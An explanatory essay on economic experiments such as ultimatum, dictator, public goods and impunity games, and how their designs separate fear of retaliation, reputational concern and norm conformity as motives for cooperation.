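# Fear of retaliation, reputation and norm conformity as motives for cooperation, and how experiments tell them apart

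## The games and the motives

People often cooperate, share or follow a rule even when doing so leaves them worse off. Economists and psychologists study this behaviour largely through *social dilemmas*, situations in which each person gains by not cooperating but everyone is better off if all cooperate. A queue is one example. Everyone benefits from the order, as the economists Fehr and Gächter note in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999), but each person would reach the front sooner by pushing in. Fear of retaliation, concern for reputation and conformity to norms could each explain why most people wait their turn. These motives are hard to tell apart because they usually lead to the same behaviour.

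Suppose an experimenter gives a woman ten dollars to divide with a stranger while other people in the room watch. If the stranger rejects her offer, neither of them gets anything. She offers four dollars. She may be afraid that the stranger would reject less, or she may not want the others to think she is greedy. Or she may offer four because she believes that most people offer about that much, or that most people think one should. She may have more than one of these motives, and an observer can't tell which from the offer alone.

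### Three motives

*Fear of retaliation* means cooperating to avoid a loss that an affected person could impose in response. The loss may be a fine, a rejected offer, or help withheld next time. Someone who calmly calculates that a fine would exceed the gain from cheating is acting from this motive, even if she doesn't feel afraid. But the affected person must have some way to retaliate, and the cooperator must think retaliation is likely enough.

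People act from *reputational concern* when they consider what observers will learn about them. Its two parts are *strategic reputation building*, which aims at later material gain, and *social image*, the desire for other people's good opinion for its own sake. Both can affect behavior in a laboratory even when only the experimenter is watching. Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998) point out in *Dictator game giving* that a participant who keeps all the money might worry about losing income because the experimenter will not invite a greedy person back. The participant might also just feel the stigma, which troubles only someone who cares what others think, whereas even a perfectly selfish person could worry about the lost income.

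If I cheat someone and she refuses to deal with me next week, that is retaliation, whereas if her neighbour refuses after hearing the story, I have lost reputation. The two are harder to tell apart when the same two people meet repeatedly, because the partner is both the person affected and the observer who forms a view.

*Norm conformity* means doing what one believes others do or approve of, even when nobody can see or punish the choice. Two kinds of belief can support it, a *descriptive belief* about what others actually do and a *normative belief* about what others consider appropriate. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) measure them separately in *Why people follow rules*. A person's two beliefs can differ. A commuter, for example, may believe that most people walk past litter on the platform and also that most people think one ought to pick it up. Both kinds of belief can support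 conformity without an audience, because people are used to imagining what others do and expect, and can still do so when alone.

Other authors define "norm" more narrowly. *Normative Foundations of Human Cooperation* (Fehr and Schurtenberger, 2018) defines a social norm as a commonly known standard of behaviour based on widely shared views about how members of a group ought to act, regardless of how they actually act. *Moral preferences in ultimatum and impunity games* (Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara, 2025) studies *personal norms*, which are an individual's own standards of right and wrong and may differ from other people's. Gächter and his co-authors also distinguish what they call intrinsic respect for rules, which means following a rule whatever others do or think about it.

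Fehr and Schurtenberger warn that researchers can attribute almost any behaviour to a norm unless they establish independently which norm applies. If the woman offers four dollars, researchers can credit a norm of sharing, but if she had offered nothing, they could have credited a norm that people may keep what they are given.

Norm conformity also overlaps with concern for social image. What earns a good opinion depends on the prevailing norms, so a person who wants to look good will feel pressure to comply with them. For this reason, Fehr and Charness (2024), in *Social Preferences*, regard models of social image as essentially models of norm compliance. Under the definitions above, someone who follows the norm only while others are watching is looking after a social image, while someone who also follows it unseen is conforming to the norm.

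### Why the motive matters

Suppose an office collects money for birthday presents by passing round a sheet on which each person writes a name and an amount. One year the organiser replaces the sheet with sealed, unmarked envelopes. Colleagues who gave to look generous, or because they feared a stingy entry would be held against them on their own birthday, no longer have a reason to give. But those who have internalized the norm, meaning they hold it as their own standard even when nobody is watching, give as before. Hiding choices therefore removes cooperation based on reputation but not cooperation based on an internalized norm.

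The giving may not last. If the total shrinks and people hear about it, those who gave because they believed others were giving will revise that belief, and some will stop. People who conform to a norm are more likely to keep giving when nobody is watching than when they learn that others are giving less.

People's motives for following rules also matter for policy. If people follow rules because of internal standards and perceived norms, cultivating shared values may work better than deterrence alone, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Why we follow rules even when no one's watching* (2025), a summary of research by Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo. But an authority that cuts enforcement should expect more violations if people obey because they fear fines. Plato raised the underlying question in his story of a ring that makes its wearer invisible. In the retelling in Il Sole 24 Ore's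 *Mind the Economy/Justice 117*, Socrates answers that a truly just person would behave the same way with the ring on.

### Rival explanations

Ruling out two of the three motives does not establish the third, because at least three other explanations can account for the same four dollars.

One motive is *social preferences*, which means caring about other people's payoffs for their own sake. A selfish person cares only about her own material payoff. In the notation of Fehr and Charness, person *i* has social preferences if her utility *U*(π*ᵢ*, π*ⱼ*) depends on both her own payoff π*ᵢ* and the payoff π*ⱼ* of at least one other person. She may be altruistic and want the stranger to have more, or she may dislike inequality and so dislike keeping ten dollars while he has none. She may also want someone to have less, and will then pay to make that person worse off. None of these preferences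 requires a threat, an observer or a norm. *Giving in Dictator Games* (Koch and Normann 2006) describes the contrast with social image as regard *for* others versus regard *by* others.

Another is *conditional cooperation*, which is cooperating more when one expects others to cooperate more. Fischbacher, Gaechter and Fehr, in *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, define it for group projects as a willingness to contribute more the more the other beneficiaries contribute. Several motives could produce this pattern of behaviour. A person might match others' contributions because she dislikes being taken advantage of, or because she wants to return a kindness. She might also be obeying a norm, since on Fehr and Schurtenberger's account a social norm requires people to contribute at least as much as the others do on average. So when people give more after learning that others give, a researcher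 cannot conclude from that alone that they are conforming to a norm.

Some apparent cooperation may come from *misunderstanding of the game*. A participant who does not realise that keeping the money pays best may give some away without any cooperative motive. Researchers then cannot be sure which game participants think they are playing, a problem that *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation* emphasises. One check, used in *Is intuition really cooperative?*, asks participants which choice earns the most for them and which earns the most for the group. Only those who answer both questions correctly count as having understood the dilemma. Researchers still disagree about how much apparent cooperation is due to confusion, and Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, object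 to a recent attempt to declare the matter settled.

### The games

Each game below has a *selfish prediction*, which is what would happen if every player cared only about their own money, reasoned correctly, and knew that the others did the same. When people systematically depart from this baseline, something other than simple money-making is affecting their choices, but a researcher cannot tell what it is from the departure alone.

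In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each decide whether to cooperate without knowing what the other will do. One version, in *The Collective Benefits of Feeling Good and Letting Go*, gives each player 40 cents and doubles whatever a player transfers to the other. If both transfer everything, each ends with 80 cents. If both keep everything, each ends with 40. If one keeps everything and the other transfers everything, the keeper ends with 120 cents and the other with nothing. Whatever the partner does, keeping everything earns a player 40 cents more than transferring everything, so two selfish players keep their money and each end with 40 cents instead of the 80 they would have had if both had transferred.

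The *public goods game* extends the dilemma to a group. In Fehr and Gächter's version, four players receive 20 tokens each and decide at the same time how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, whoever contributed it. If player *i* contributes *gᵢ* tokens, her earnings are

π*ᵢ* = 20 − *gᵢ* + 0.4 × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + *g*₃ + *g*₄).

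Each token a player contributes returns 0.4 tokens to her, a net loss of 0.6, but returns 1.6 to the group as a whole. If everyone contributes everything, each player earns 32 tokens, against 20 if nobody contributes. But a player who contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything earns 44, and the others earn 24 each. Contributing nothing is therefore a *dominant strategy*, meaning it earns a player the most whatever the others do, so selfish players are predicted to contribute nothing.

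Fehr and Gächter also ran the game with a second stage that makes retaliation possible. Players see what each member contributed and can then assign up to ten punishment points to any of them. Each point takes away a tenth of the target's first-stage earnings. One point costs the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30. A selfish player in a one-shot encounter will never pay this, since the fine brings her nothing. If all players are selfish and know this about one another, they expect no fines and contribute nothing, as they would without the second stage.

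The *dictator game* is the simplest sharing game. One player, the dictator, divides a sum of money between herself and a recipient. The recipient makes no decision, so a selfish dictator keeps everything.

In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the proposal. If he accepts, they divide the money as proposed; if he rejects, both get nothing. A selfish responder accepts any positive amount, because something is better than nothing, and a selfish proposer who foresees this offers the smallest amount possible. This prediction assumes that the responder's threats to reject low offers are empty. If a proposer believed that the responder would refuse anything below half, her best reply would be to offer half. Güth and Kocher (2013) observe in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* that any division can be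 an equilibrium in this way. Requiring that players make only threats they would gain from carrying out rules out the larger offers.

A generous offer in the ultimatum game may therefore come from fairness or, as Jiao and Zhao (2023) put it in *Individualism, Collectivism, and Allocation Behavior*, from fear of payback. The dictator game removes that fear, but it also removes the recipient's whole role.

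The *impunity game* separates the motives more precisely. The responder can still reject an offer, but he then loses only his own share, and the proposer keeps hers. In the version Bolton and colleagues describe, the proposer must choose between an equal split and an unequal one that still leaves the responder something. Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara let the proposer offer any amount and never tell her about a rejection, so the responder cannot punish her even symbolically. Selfish players are predicted to act as they would in the ultimatum game, with the proposer offering as little as the rules allow and the responder accepting it.

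*Helping games* introduce reputation as a motive. *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game* (Engelmann and Fischbacher, 2009) uses a version in which a computer pairs the players anew in each of 80 rounds and makes one of each pair the donor. The donor can pay 6 points to give the recipient 15. A player's record lists how often he helped in his last five turns as donor. The record is public for one half of the session, when donors who meet him can see it, and private for the other half.

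A selfish donor never helps if his record is private, but he might if it is public and he expects later donors to favour people who have helped. If all the players are selfish and know this, nobody rewards a good record, so nobody tries to build one. Private records also help separate two motives for helping. When a donor with a public record helps someone with a good record, he may be rewarding that person or trying to improve his own reputation. A donor with a private record cannot be trying to impress the other players.

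Researchers can add a *third-party punishment* stage to many of these games. An outsider watches how one player treats another and can then spend her own money to reduce the first player's payoff, which a selfish outsider would never do.

### How researchers run the games

In a *one-shot game*, a player meets each partner only once. Participants may still play many rounds, as long as their partners keep changing. Fehr and Gächter, for example, re-sorted 24 people into new groups of four in each of ten rounds, and compared them with groups that stayed together. When the same group plays *repeatedly*, a player who cheats in one round can lose by it in later rounds. Selfish players are still predicted not to cooperate if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody cooperates in that round, so there is no future cooperation to protect in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies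 back to the first round. But if some members are conditional cooperators, even a selfish player gains by contributing for a while to keep them contributing.

The *strategy method* asks a participant for a choice in every possible situation, not only the one that occurs. An ultimatum responder might state the lowest offer he would accept before seeing any offer. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo asked participants whether they would follow a rule if few others followed it, if about half did, and so on up to nearly everyone. This method lets researchers see how one person's behaviour depends on what others do, including in cases that would rarely arise in live play. However, deciding in advance makes the decision somewhat less emotional, and anger may be part of why people reject low offers.

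In most laboratory games, the players are anonymous to one another, but the experimenter can usually work out who did what. Under a *double-blind procedure*, neither the other players nor the experimenter can link a choice to a person. Bolton and colleagues describe how Elizabeth Hoffman and her co-authors did this in a dictator game. Most dictators received an envelope with ten one-dollar bills and ten slips of paper. In private, each left ten items in the envelope, in any mixture of bills and slips, kept the rest, and dropped the envelope into a common box. A few envelopes had held only slips from the start, so one that came back without money did not prove that anyone had been selfish. This removes the dictator's reputation as a motive for giving, though she may still have views about what people in her position ought to give.

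## What theory predicts, and what would identify each motive

Economists can write all the motives for the woman's four-dollar offer into one *utility function*, a formula that scores each possible offer by how much she would like its consequences:

*U*(*a*) = *m* − *pL* + *vR* − *φg*(|*a* − *n*|) + *αw*

She offers an amount *a* and keeps *m* in money if nobody retaliates. She would lose *L* if somebody did, which she thinks will happen with probability *p*, so her expected loss is *pL*. *R* is the value of the reputation her offer earns, in later income and in other people's good opinion. It counts only if somebody can see the offer, in which case *v* is 1; otherwise *v* is 0. She believes the norm requires an offer of *n*. The function *g* grows with the gap between her offer and *n*, and *φ* measures how much the gap bothers her. The stranger's payoff is *w*, and *α* is how much she cares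 about it.

Four dollars can be her best offer for different reasons. Suppose she cares only about money and expects the stranger to reject any offer below four half the time, but an offer of four or more only one time in twenty. Offering nothing earns her 5 dollars on average, and offering four earns her 5.70. Now suppose the stranger can't reject, but people who consider four dollars decent are watching, and their good opinion is worth five dollars to her. Offering four is then worth 6 + 5 = 11 to her, while keeping everything is worth 10. Or suppose the stranger still can't reject and nobody is watching, but she believes the norm is an even split. If *φ* is 0.5 and *g* squares the gap, offering four is worth 6 − 0.5 = 5.50, which beats the 5 she would get from offering either three or five.

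Knowing that a proposer feared rejection isn't enough to explain her offer without also knowing how likely she thought rejection was. Castillo, Cross and Freer cite the economist Charles Manski for the general point that researchers cannot identify people's decision rules separately from their beliefs. To separate the two, researchers have to measure the beliefs or change the game so that the beliefs no longer matter.

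### Switching the terms off

A change to the game can set one of the terms to zero. The table shows the predicted effect of five such changes on cooperation. Each column assumes that only one motive sustains cooperation.

| Change to the game | Fear of retaliation | Strategic reputation building | Social image | Norm conformity | Social preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The affected person can no longer respond | Falls | Same | Same | Same | Same |
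| Partners change every round and nobody sees past records | Falls, unless the partner can respond within the round | Falls | Same | Same | Same |
| Nobody, including the experimenter, can link the choice to the person | Falls if the affected person can't tell whom to blame | Falls | Falls | Same | Same |
| Players learn that few others cooperate or approve of cooperating | May fall | May fall | May fall | Falls | Same |
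| Cooperating no longer benefits anyone else | Falls, since defecting harms nobody | Same | Same | Same, if the rule still applies | Falls |

Most of these changes affect more than one column. For example, players who learn that few others approve of cooperating also have less reason to expect a fine or a bad reputation for defecting. A pattern across several changes is therefore more informative than any single one. If people keep cooperating when no one can retaliate or observe them, but cooperation collapses when they learn that others don't cooperate, the motive looks like norm conformity. It might still be reciprocity, which the last column leaves out by assuming that people care about others to a fixed degree.

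### How large a threat is enough

The retaliation term gives exact predictions for a selfish player. In Fehr and Gächter's public goods game, each token a player contributes costs her a net 0.6, so withholding all 20 gains her 12, whatever the others do. If she must contribute all or nothing, and contributors pay no fines, she contributes when the fine she expects for withholding is above 12.

It takes little punishment to deter a player from withholding her contribution in a cooperative group. If she alone contributes nothing, each punishment point takes away 4.4 of her 44 tokens. One point from each of the others costs her 13.2 tokens and costs them 1 token apiece. But this deters her only if she is nearly sure that the points will come. If she thinks there is only an even chance, her expected loss is 6.6 tokens and she withholds. In a group where nobody else contributes, she earns only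 20 tokens and each point takes away just 2, so it takes seven points to deter her even if she is certain to receive them. If the group sometimes fines contributors too, her decision depends on how much larger a fine she expects for withholding than for contributing.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma the threat is the loss of future cooperation. Suppose a player earns 5 by defecting on a cooperator, 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 if she cooperates alone. After each round the game continues with probability *δ*. Her partner retaliates permanently: he cooperates until she defects and then never cooperates again. If she always cooperates, she expects 3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + …, which comes to 3/(1 − *δ*). If she defects, she gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperating is at least as good when

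3 ≥ 5(1 − *δ*) + *δ*, that is, when *δ* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

This calculation assumes that the player knows her partner's strategy. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, also consider a player who thinks her partner is as likely to defect from the start as to follow the retaliating strategy. Because she risks earning 0 in the first round, she needs a higher chance that the game will continue to make cooperation worthwhile, and for these payoffs the threshold rises to 0.6. When the chance of continuing is 0.75, she should cooperate even if she thinks there is only a 20% chance that her partner follows the retaliating strategy.

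Neither threshold guarantees cooperation, because if both players expect defection, defecting is still the best reply. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 participants. In their seventh repeated game, 49% of participants cooperated in the first round when the chance of continuing was high enough to sustain cooperation, compared with 14% when it was too low. Fear of losing future cooperation would produce this gap. The 14% need another explanation, since a selfish player who understood the game would have defected.

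### Reputation among selfish players

When everyone knows which round is the last, the backward reasoning described earlier implies that selfish players should defect in every round. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that a little doubt about whether the other player is selfish overturns this result. Suppose Ann is selfish, but Ben thinks there is a small probability *q* that she plays *tit-for-tat*, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying Ben's previous move.

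The argument is easier to follow if we rescale the payoffs above so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0. Defecting on a cooperator is then worth 2, and cooperating with a defector −0.5. If Ann defects on a cooperating Ben, he knows she is selfish. Both then defect in every remaining round and earn nothing more, so the most she can get by defecting is 2.

If Ann keeps imitating tit-for-tat, Ben has a reason to keep cooperating. By cooperating until she defects, he can expect at least *qn* − 0.5 over the *n* rounds that remain, because with probability *q* she never defects first. His equilibrium strategy must earn him at least that much. Ann's earnings from playing tit-for-tat can't fall more than 2.5 short of his, so they too grow with the number of rounds left. With enough rounds left, imitation is worth more to her than the one-time gain of 2 from defecting. Kreps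 and colleagues prove that she imitates tit-for-tat with certainty while more than (2*a* − 4*b* + 2*q*)/*q* rounds remain, where *a* is the payoff from defecting on a cooperator and *b* the payoff from cooperating alone. For these payoffs that is 6/*q* + 2, or 62 rounds if Ben thinks there is one chance in ten that she plays tit-for-tat.

The number of rounds in which anyone defects also has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the length of the game, so selfish players can cooperate through nearly all of a long enough game. But the limit is very loose. In one example from the paper, the formula allows for defection in the last ten rounds even when Ben is certain that Ann plays tit-for-tat, although he should then defect only in the last round. For a ten-round experiment with *q* = 0.1, the proof doesn't guarantee any cooperation, though cooperation may still be possible.

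Suppose Ben knows that Ann is selfish, but she isn't sure that he knows. She will play tit-for-tat to try to fool him, and he will act as though he is fooled because he gains from it too. Two selfish people can therefore cooperate for most of a game even when each believes the other is selfish.

Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model directly and found that it predicted behaviour well. Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) found that participants come to cooperate conditionally up to some round and then stop. Once a pair has established cooperation, the first defection comes earlier as players gain experience. Strategic reputation building predicts that cooperation will collapse shortly before a known end, whereas someone who simply likes her partner to do well has no reason to stop in the last round. But a conditional cooperator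 will also stop if she expects her partner to, so the collapse does not prove that everyone was cooperating strategically.

### A term for norms

The norm term in the utility function comes from a model by Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015), in *Norms Make Preferences Social*. A dictator divides a pie of size 2, keeps *x*, and believes that she ought to keep 1. Her utility is

*U*(*x*) = *x* − *φg*(|*x* − 1|),

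where *g* rises ever more steeply as she moves away from an even split. People may share the same norm and differ only in *φ*, their sensitivity to it. With ten dollars and a *g* that squares the gap, a dictator with a *φ* of 0.1 gives nothing, one with 0.5 gives four dollars and one with 5 gives 4.90. But *φ* is not a measure of generosity. If the dictator has earned the money and the norm lets her keep it, the most norm-abiding person keeps everything, just as the least norm-abiding one does.

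In the ultimatum game, the model predicts that responders who care about a norm of equal division will reject low offers. A proposer who cares nothing for the norm, but expects to face such a responder, offers the least she thinks he will accept. Her offer depends entirely on her belief about how sensitive he is to the norm, so she acts from fear of retaliation only because she expects him to conform to it.

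To measure sensitivity to norms separately, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov had participants walk a stick figure past five red traffic lights on a screen. Each light turned green after five seconds. Participants lost 8 cents for every second they took, so waiting at all the lights cost 2 euros, and they could walk on at any time without penalty. Waiting benefited nobody else, so neither selfishness nor concern for others' payoffs could explain it. Among participants who were told that the rule was to wait for green, 62.5% waited at every light, compared with 12.5% of those who were told only that the lights would change.

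Participants then played a public goods game in groups of four. The researchers had grouped the people who waited longest together, without telling them. Groups of rule-followers and groups of rule-breakers both began by contributing about 58% of their money, but by the tenth round the rule-followers were contributing 64% and the rule-breakers 29%. In groups formed at random, people who had waited at the lights contributed no more than anyone else. This counts against the idea that waiting at the lights is just a sign of altruism, since altruists should give more in any group. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov conclude that rule-followers come to the game with a norm of contributing as long as others do. But there were only nine groups of each kind, and the direct evidence that rule-followers respond more to others' contributions is weak.

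Rule-followers gave more than rule-breakers as dictators and demanded more as ultimatum responders, but they offered no more as ultimatum proposers. The model predicts this result for proposers because even rule-breakers have to worry about rejection in that role.

Participants may have waited at the lights to please the experimenter. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov accept this but count it as norm-following, because they see no other reason to care what the experimenter wants. Protecting one's social image seems to be another reason. A person who waits because the experimenter might think badly of her might walk straight through if she were sure that nobody would ever look at the data.

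Another objection is that a researcher who may choose the norm after seeing the results can explain anything with it. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2021), in *A Theory of Injunctive Norms*, concede that critics are right to worry about these "modeler degrees of freedom". Many researchers respond by measuring the norm in a separate experiment, but Kimbrough and Vostroknutov derive it from the payoffs. In their theory, a person compares an outcome with each possible outcome that would have paid her more, and her dissatisfaction is the sum of the differences. The norm is the outcome with the least total dissatisfaction across people. Suppose two people can end up with either (8, 2) or (5, 5). Each outcome leaves one person 3 short, so the theory ranks them equally. If (2, 8) is also possible, total dissatisfaction is 9 at each unequal outcome and 6 at the equal one, so equal division becomes the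 norm. A researcher can work this out before anyone plays, so the results can contradict the theory.

Both of their models concern what people ought to do. Saruya and Yagasaki (2025), in *Norms and Emotions*, add beliefs about what others actually do. In their model, a person forms a standard from what she thinks others admire and what she thinks is common, and feels pride if she exceeds it and shame if she falls short.

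### Punishment depends on people who hold the norm

Because fining is costly, a purely selfish group would have no punishers to fear. Dutta, Levine and Modica (2021), in *The whip and the Bible*, build a model around this problem. Some members of a group, whom they call acolytes, have internalized its norm and feel guilty if they break it. The rest, the opportunists, respond only to incentives. Anyone who falls short of the required contribution gives off a bad signal, and someone who complies gives one off by mistake with probability *e*. Another member sees the signal and can report it, which leads to a penalty *P*. Reporting has a cost, so only acolytes do it. If acolytes make up a share *s* of the group, complying lowers an opportunist's chance of a penalty from *s* to *se*, and he will make a contribution that costs him *y* only if

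*y* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*)*P*.

If half the members are acolytes and the error rate is 20%, a penalty of 30 is just enough to make an opportunist bear a cost of 12. If only a quarter are acolytes, the same penalty makes him bear a cost of at most 6, and if there are none, he contributes nothing however large the penalty. His fear of retaliation depends on how many other people care about the norm, so an experiment that weakened the norm would also weaken the fear.

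Dutta and colleagues then ask what level of punishment is best for a group. In a laboratory, where people arrive with norms they already hold, this level first rises and then falls as the share of acolytes grows. When acolytes are scarce, each additional one makes punishment more effective, so the group does better with more of it. When they are plentiful, they contribute so much themselves that punishing the others is no longer worth the cost. An experimenter who sees little punishment therefore can't tell from this alone whether few participants hold the norm or nearly all do.

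The model can reproduce Fehr and Gächter's results for groups that changed every round. Average contributions in the final round were 1.9 tokens without punishment and 12.3 with it. Dutta and colleagues assume that 47% of participants are acolytes, each willing to give up about 3 tokens for the sake of the norm, and predict a contribution of 12.2 with punishment. In the model, then, a modest amount of guilt can raise contributions substantially if it makes people willing to punish. This is a weak test, however, because they adjusted two parameters to match contributions and overall welfare. Their forecast for a set of ultimatum games is a stronger test because it used parameters estimated from other experiments. They predicted an average offer of $3.25 out of $10 and a 22% rejection rate for low offers. The actual figures were $3.63 and 16%.

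### Why the motives need not add up

The utility function adds its terms together, and it is tempting to divide up cooperation in the same way, with so many percentage points due to fear and so many to reputation. This generally doesn't work. Suppose an experimenter runs a game in four versions and finds these (invented) rates of cooperation:

| | No punishment | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| **No reputation** | 30% | 60% |
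| **Reputation** | 55% | 65% |

How much cooperation punishment explains depends on whether reputation is already part of the game. Adding punishment to the bare game raises cooperation by 30 points, from 30% to 60%. Adding it to a game with reputation raises cooperation by 10 points, from 55% to 65%. Likewise, reputation explains 25 points if the experimenter adds it first and 5 if she adds it second. If the two effects added up, 85% of people would cooperate in the game with both, rather than 65%.

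A simple explanation for the shortfall is that either incentive alone is enough for some people. Suppose that adding an incentive never stops anyone from cooperating and that nobody needs both. Then out of every hundred people, 30 cooperate anyway, 10 cooperate only if there is punishment, 5 cooperate only if their reputation is at stake, and 20 cooperate if there is either. There is no good answer to whether fear or reputation is the real reason those 20 cooperate in the game with both, since either would have been enough.

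A *stepwise* design adds or removes one motive at a time in a fixed order, as Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo do in their rule-following experiments. An experimenter who started with the bare game, added punishment and then added reputation would see cooperation rates of 30%, 60% and 65%. She would credit punishment with 30 points and reputation with 5, and conclude that reputation hardly matters. If she had added reputation first, she would have seen 30%, 55% and 65%, and credited reputation with 25 points and punishment with 10. Each order omits the game with only the second motive added, so neither would show her that the estimates depend on the order.

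A *full factorial* design runs every combination, so the experimenter can see that punishment raises cooperation by 20 points less when reputation is also present. Statisticians call this difference an *interaction*. She could still average each motive's effect over the two orders of adding them, which would split the rise from 30% to 65% into 20 points for punishment and 15 for reputation. But this is a convention for dividing the overlap, and it doesn't show why any particular person cooperated.

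A factorial design needs four versions of the game to test two motives, eight to test three and sixteen to test four. In a two-by-two design, estimating the interaction as precisely as the average effect of one motive takes about four times as many participants. Some combinations are also hard to create. Players can't fine someone for contributing too little without learning what that person contributed, so a version with punishment but no reputation always has observers. Changing the groups every round and withholding past records removes the strategic value of a good reputation, but a player may still dislike looking greedy to strangers.

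Even a full factorial design can mislead if a treatment changes more than the experimenter intended. A fine imposes a cost, but people may also learn from it that others disapprove of the behaviour. If cooperation falls from 60% to 30% when the experimenter removes the fine, some people may have stopped cooperating because they no longer fear it, and others because they take its removal to mean that withholding is now acceptable. The experimenter would then have weakened both fear and the norm when she meant to remove only fear. Removing the fine could also encourage cooperation, if people had taken it as a sign that cheating was common and think better of one another once it is gone.

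In the traffic-light experiment, stating a rule with no penalty raised full compliance from 12.5% to 62.5%, so it is plausible that a fine works partly by telling people what the rule is. The experiment did not involve fines, so it can't show how much of a fine's effect comes from that message. To find out, an experimenter studying fines could add a version that states the rule but has no fine, and ask participants in every version what they think others do and approve of. If cooperation held up with the stated rule alone, that would suggest fear of the fine was not sustaining it.

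## Bargaining experiments that remove the power to reject

In a bargaining game, the responder can retaliate only by rejecting the offer, and an experimenter can remove that power by changing one rule. Many researchers compare the ultimatum game with the dictator game, where the recipient cannot reject. They subtract what dictators give from what proposers offer and treat the difference as the effect of fear of rejection. The comparison is good evidence that this fear matters, but much weaker evidence of how much of an offer it explains.

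### How a selfish proposer can look generous

Suppose a proposer has ten dollars to divide and cares only about her own money. She can offer any whole number of dollars from one to five, and she expects the responder to accept each offer with the made-up probability shown below.

| Offer | Chance that he accepts | What she keeps if he accepts | What she earns on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 20% | $9 | $1.80 |
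| $2 | 40% | $8 | $3.20 |
| $3 | 65% | $7 | $4.55 |
| $4 | 90% | $6 | $5.40 |
| $5 | 100% | $5 | $5.00 |

This proposer's best offer is four dollars. Offering three would leave her a dollar richer if the responder accepted, but he would refuse too often for her to earn more on average. Fairness plays no part in her choice, so as a dictator she would give nothing. Subtracting her dictator offer from her ultimatum offer therefore correctly attributes all four dollars to fear of rejection.

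Even a proposer who cares nothing about fairness might offer half. She would need to be only a little more pessimistic. If she thought the chance that he would accept four dollars was below five in six, or about 83%, an even split would earn her more on average. She might also offer half because she dislikes risk. If the value she puts on money grows with its square root, offering four is worth 0.9 × √6 ≈ 2.20 to her and offering five is worth √5 ≈ 2.24.

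*Tests of Difference Aversion to Explain Anomalies in Simple Bargaining Games* (Kagel and Wolfe, 2000) reports that in a $10 ultimatum game run by Roth and his co-authors, American responders refused offers of 30% or less at least half the time. Proposers typically offer 40 to 50% of the money. Güth and Kocher point out that, given how often responders refuse, offering about 40% or half also earns a proposer the most. Both a fair-minded proposer and a shrewd, selfish one would therefore make a typical ultimatum offer.

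Some proposers offer less than that, even in experiments where low offers earn them less on average, and they continue to do so after several rounds of practice. *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game* (Rotemberg, 2006) suggests that they are willing to gamble. Two selfish proposers with the same beliefs about rejection can thus make different offers because one minds the risk less.

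### Comparing the two games

In *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994) asked whether fairness alone could explain why proposers offer so much. If it could, people should give as much to a recipient who has no say (the dictator game) as to a responder who can refuse (the ultimatum game). They ran both games with real and with imaginary money. As Bolton and colleagues describe the dictator game, each participant played once with an anonymous partner in another room. Participants were told that the money was "provisionally allocated" to each pair and that the person in room A could propose how to divide it. The sum was $5, or $10 in a further paid experiment.

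With real money at stake, about half of the ultimatum proposers offered an even split, compared with about 20% of the dictators. In the $10 dictator game, 79% of the 24 dictators gave something. The most common gift was $3 and the average was $2.33. Doubling the money didn't change the pattern.

Each person played only one game, so the experiment can't show what any individual would have done in the other. But if the two groups were alike, at least 30% of people would split the money evenly if the other person could refuse the offer, and keep more for themselves if not. Forsythe and colleagues concluded that fairness alone cannot explain ultimatum offers. Most dictators still gave money to people who had no way to retaliate, so fear of rejection can't be the only motive for giving.

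Forsythe and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the paid games, but the results of the unpaid ultimatum game varied from one occasion to the next. A rejection costs the proposer nothing when the money is imaginary, so an unpaid ultimatum game is a poor test for fear of rejection.

The gap between the games is also a problem for one well-known theory of social preferences. In Fehr and Schmidt's *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, a person who earns *x* while the other player earns *y* has the utility

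*U* = *x* − *α* max(*y* − *x*, 0) − *β* max(*x* − *y*, 0),

where *α* measures how much she dislikes being behind and *β* how much she dislikes being ahead. A dictator who gives away a dollar loses that dollar but narrows her lead by two, which is worth 2*β* to her. She therefore shares equally if *β* is above ½ and keeps everything if it is below.

A proposer with a *β* above ½ offers half in both the dictator game and the ultimatum game. One with a lower *β* offers only as much as she must. A responder accepts any share above *α*/(1 + 2*α*), which is a third of the money if his *α* is 1, 44% if it is 4, and always less than half, however much he dislikes being behind. Someone who would keep everything as a dictator should therefore never need to offer half, and the theory predicts the same proportion of even splits in both games. Rotemberg objects that this plainly doesn't happen. A more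 flexible version of the theory, in which the dislike of being ahead grows with the size of the lead, can explain gifts between nothing and half. But it still predicts equal numbers of even splits, so it doesn't account for people who split evenly only when the responder can reject the offer.

Researchers still use the dictator game to check whether a change in offers reflects a change in what proposers want. Maus (2024) added an extremely unfair option to an ultimatum game. Responders became more willing to accept a somewhat unfair offer, and proposers tended to switch to it from the fair offer, but only if the fair offer wasn't exactly equal. Proposers might have come to care less about fairness or expected less resistance. Additional dictator games suggested that their preferences over outcomes had not changed, which makes it more likely that their expectations had changed.

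### Refusals that don't hurt the proposer

In the impunity game, unlike the dictator game, the responder can refuse an offer, but refusing doesn't reduce the proposer's payoff. Bolton and Zwick used it in 1995 to test whether proposers make fair offers because they fear punishment or because the experimenter is watching.

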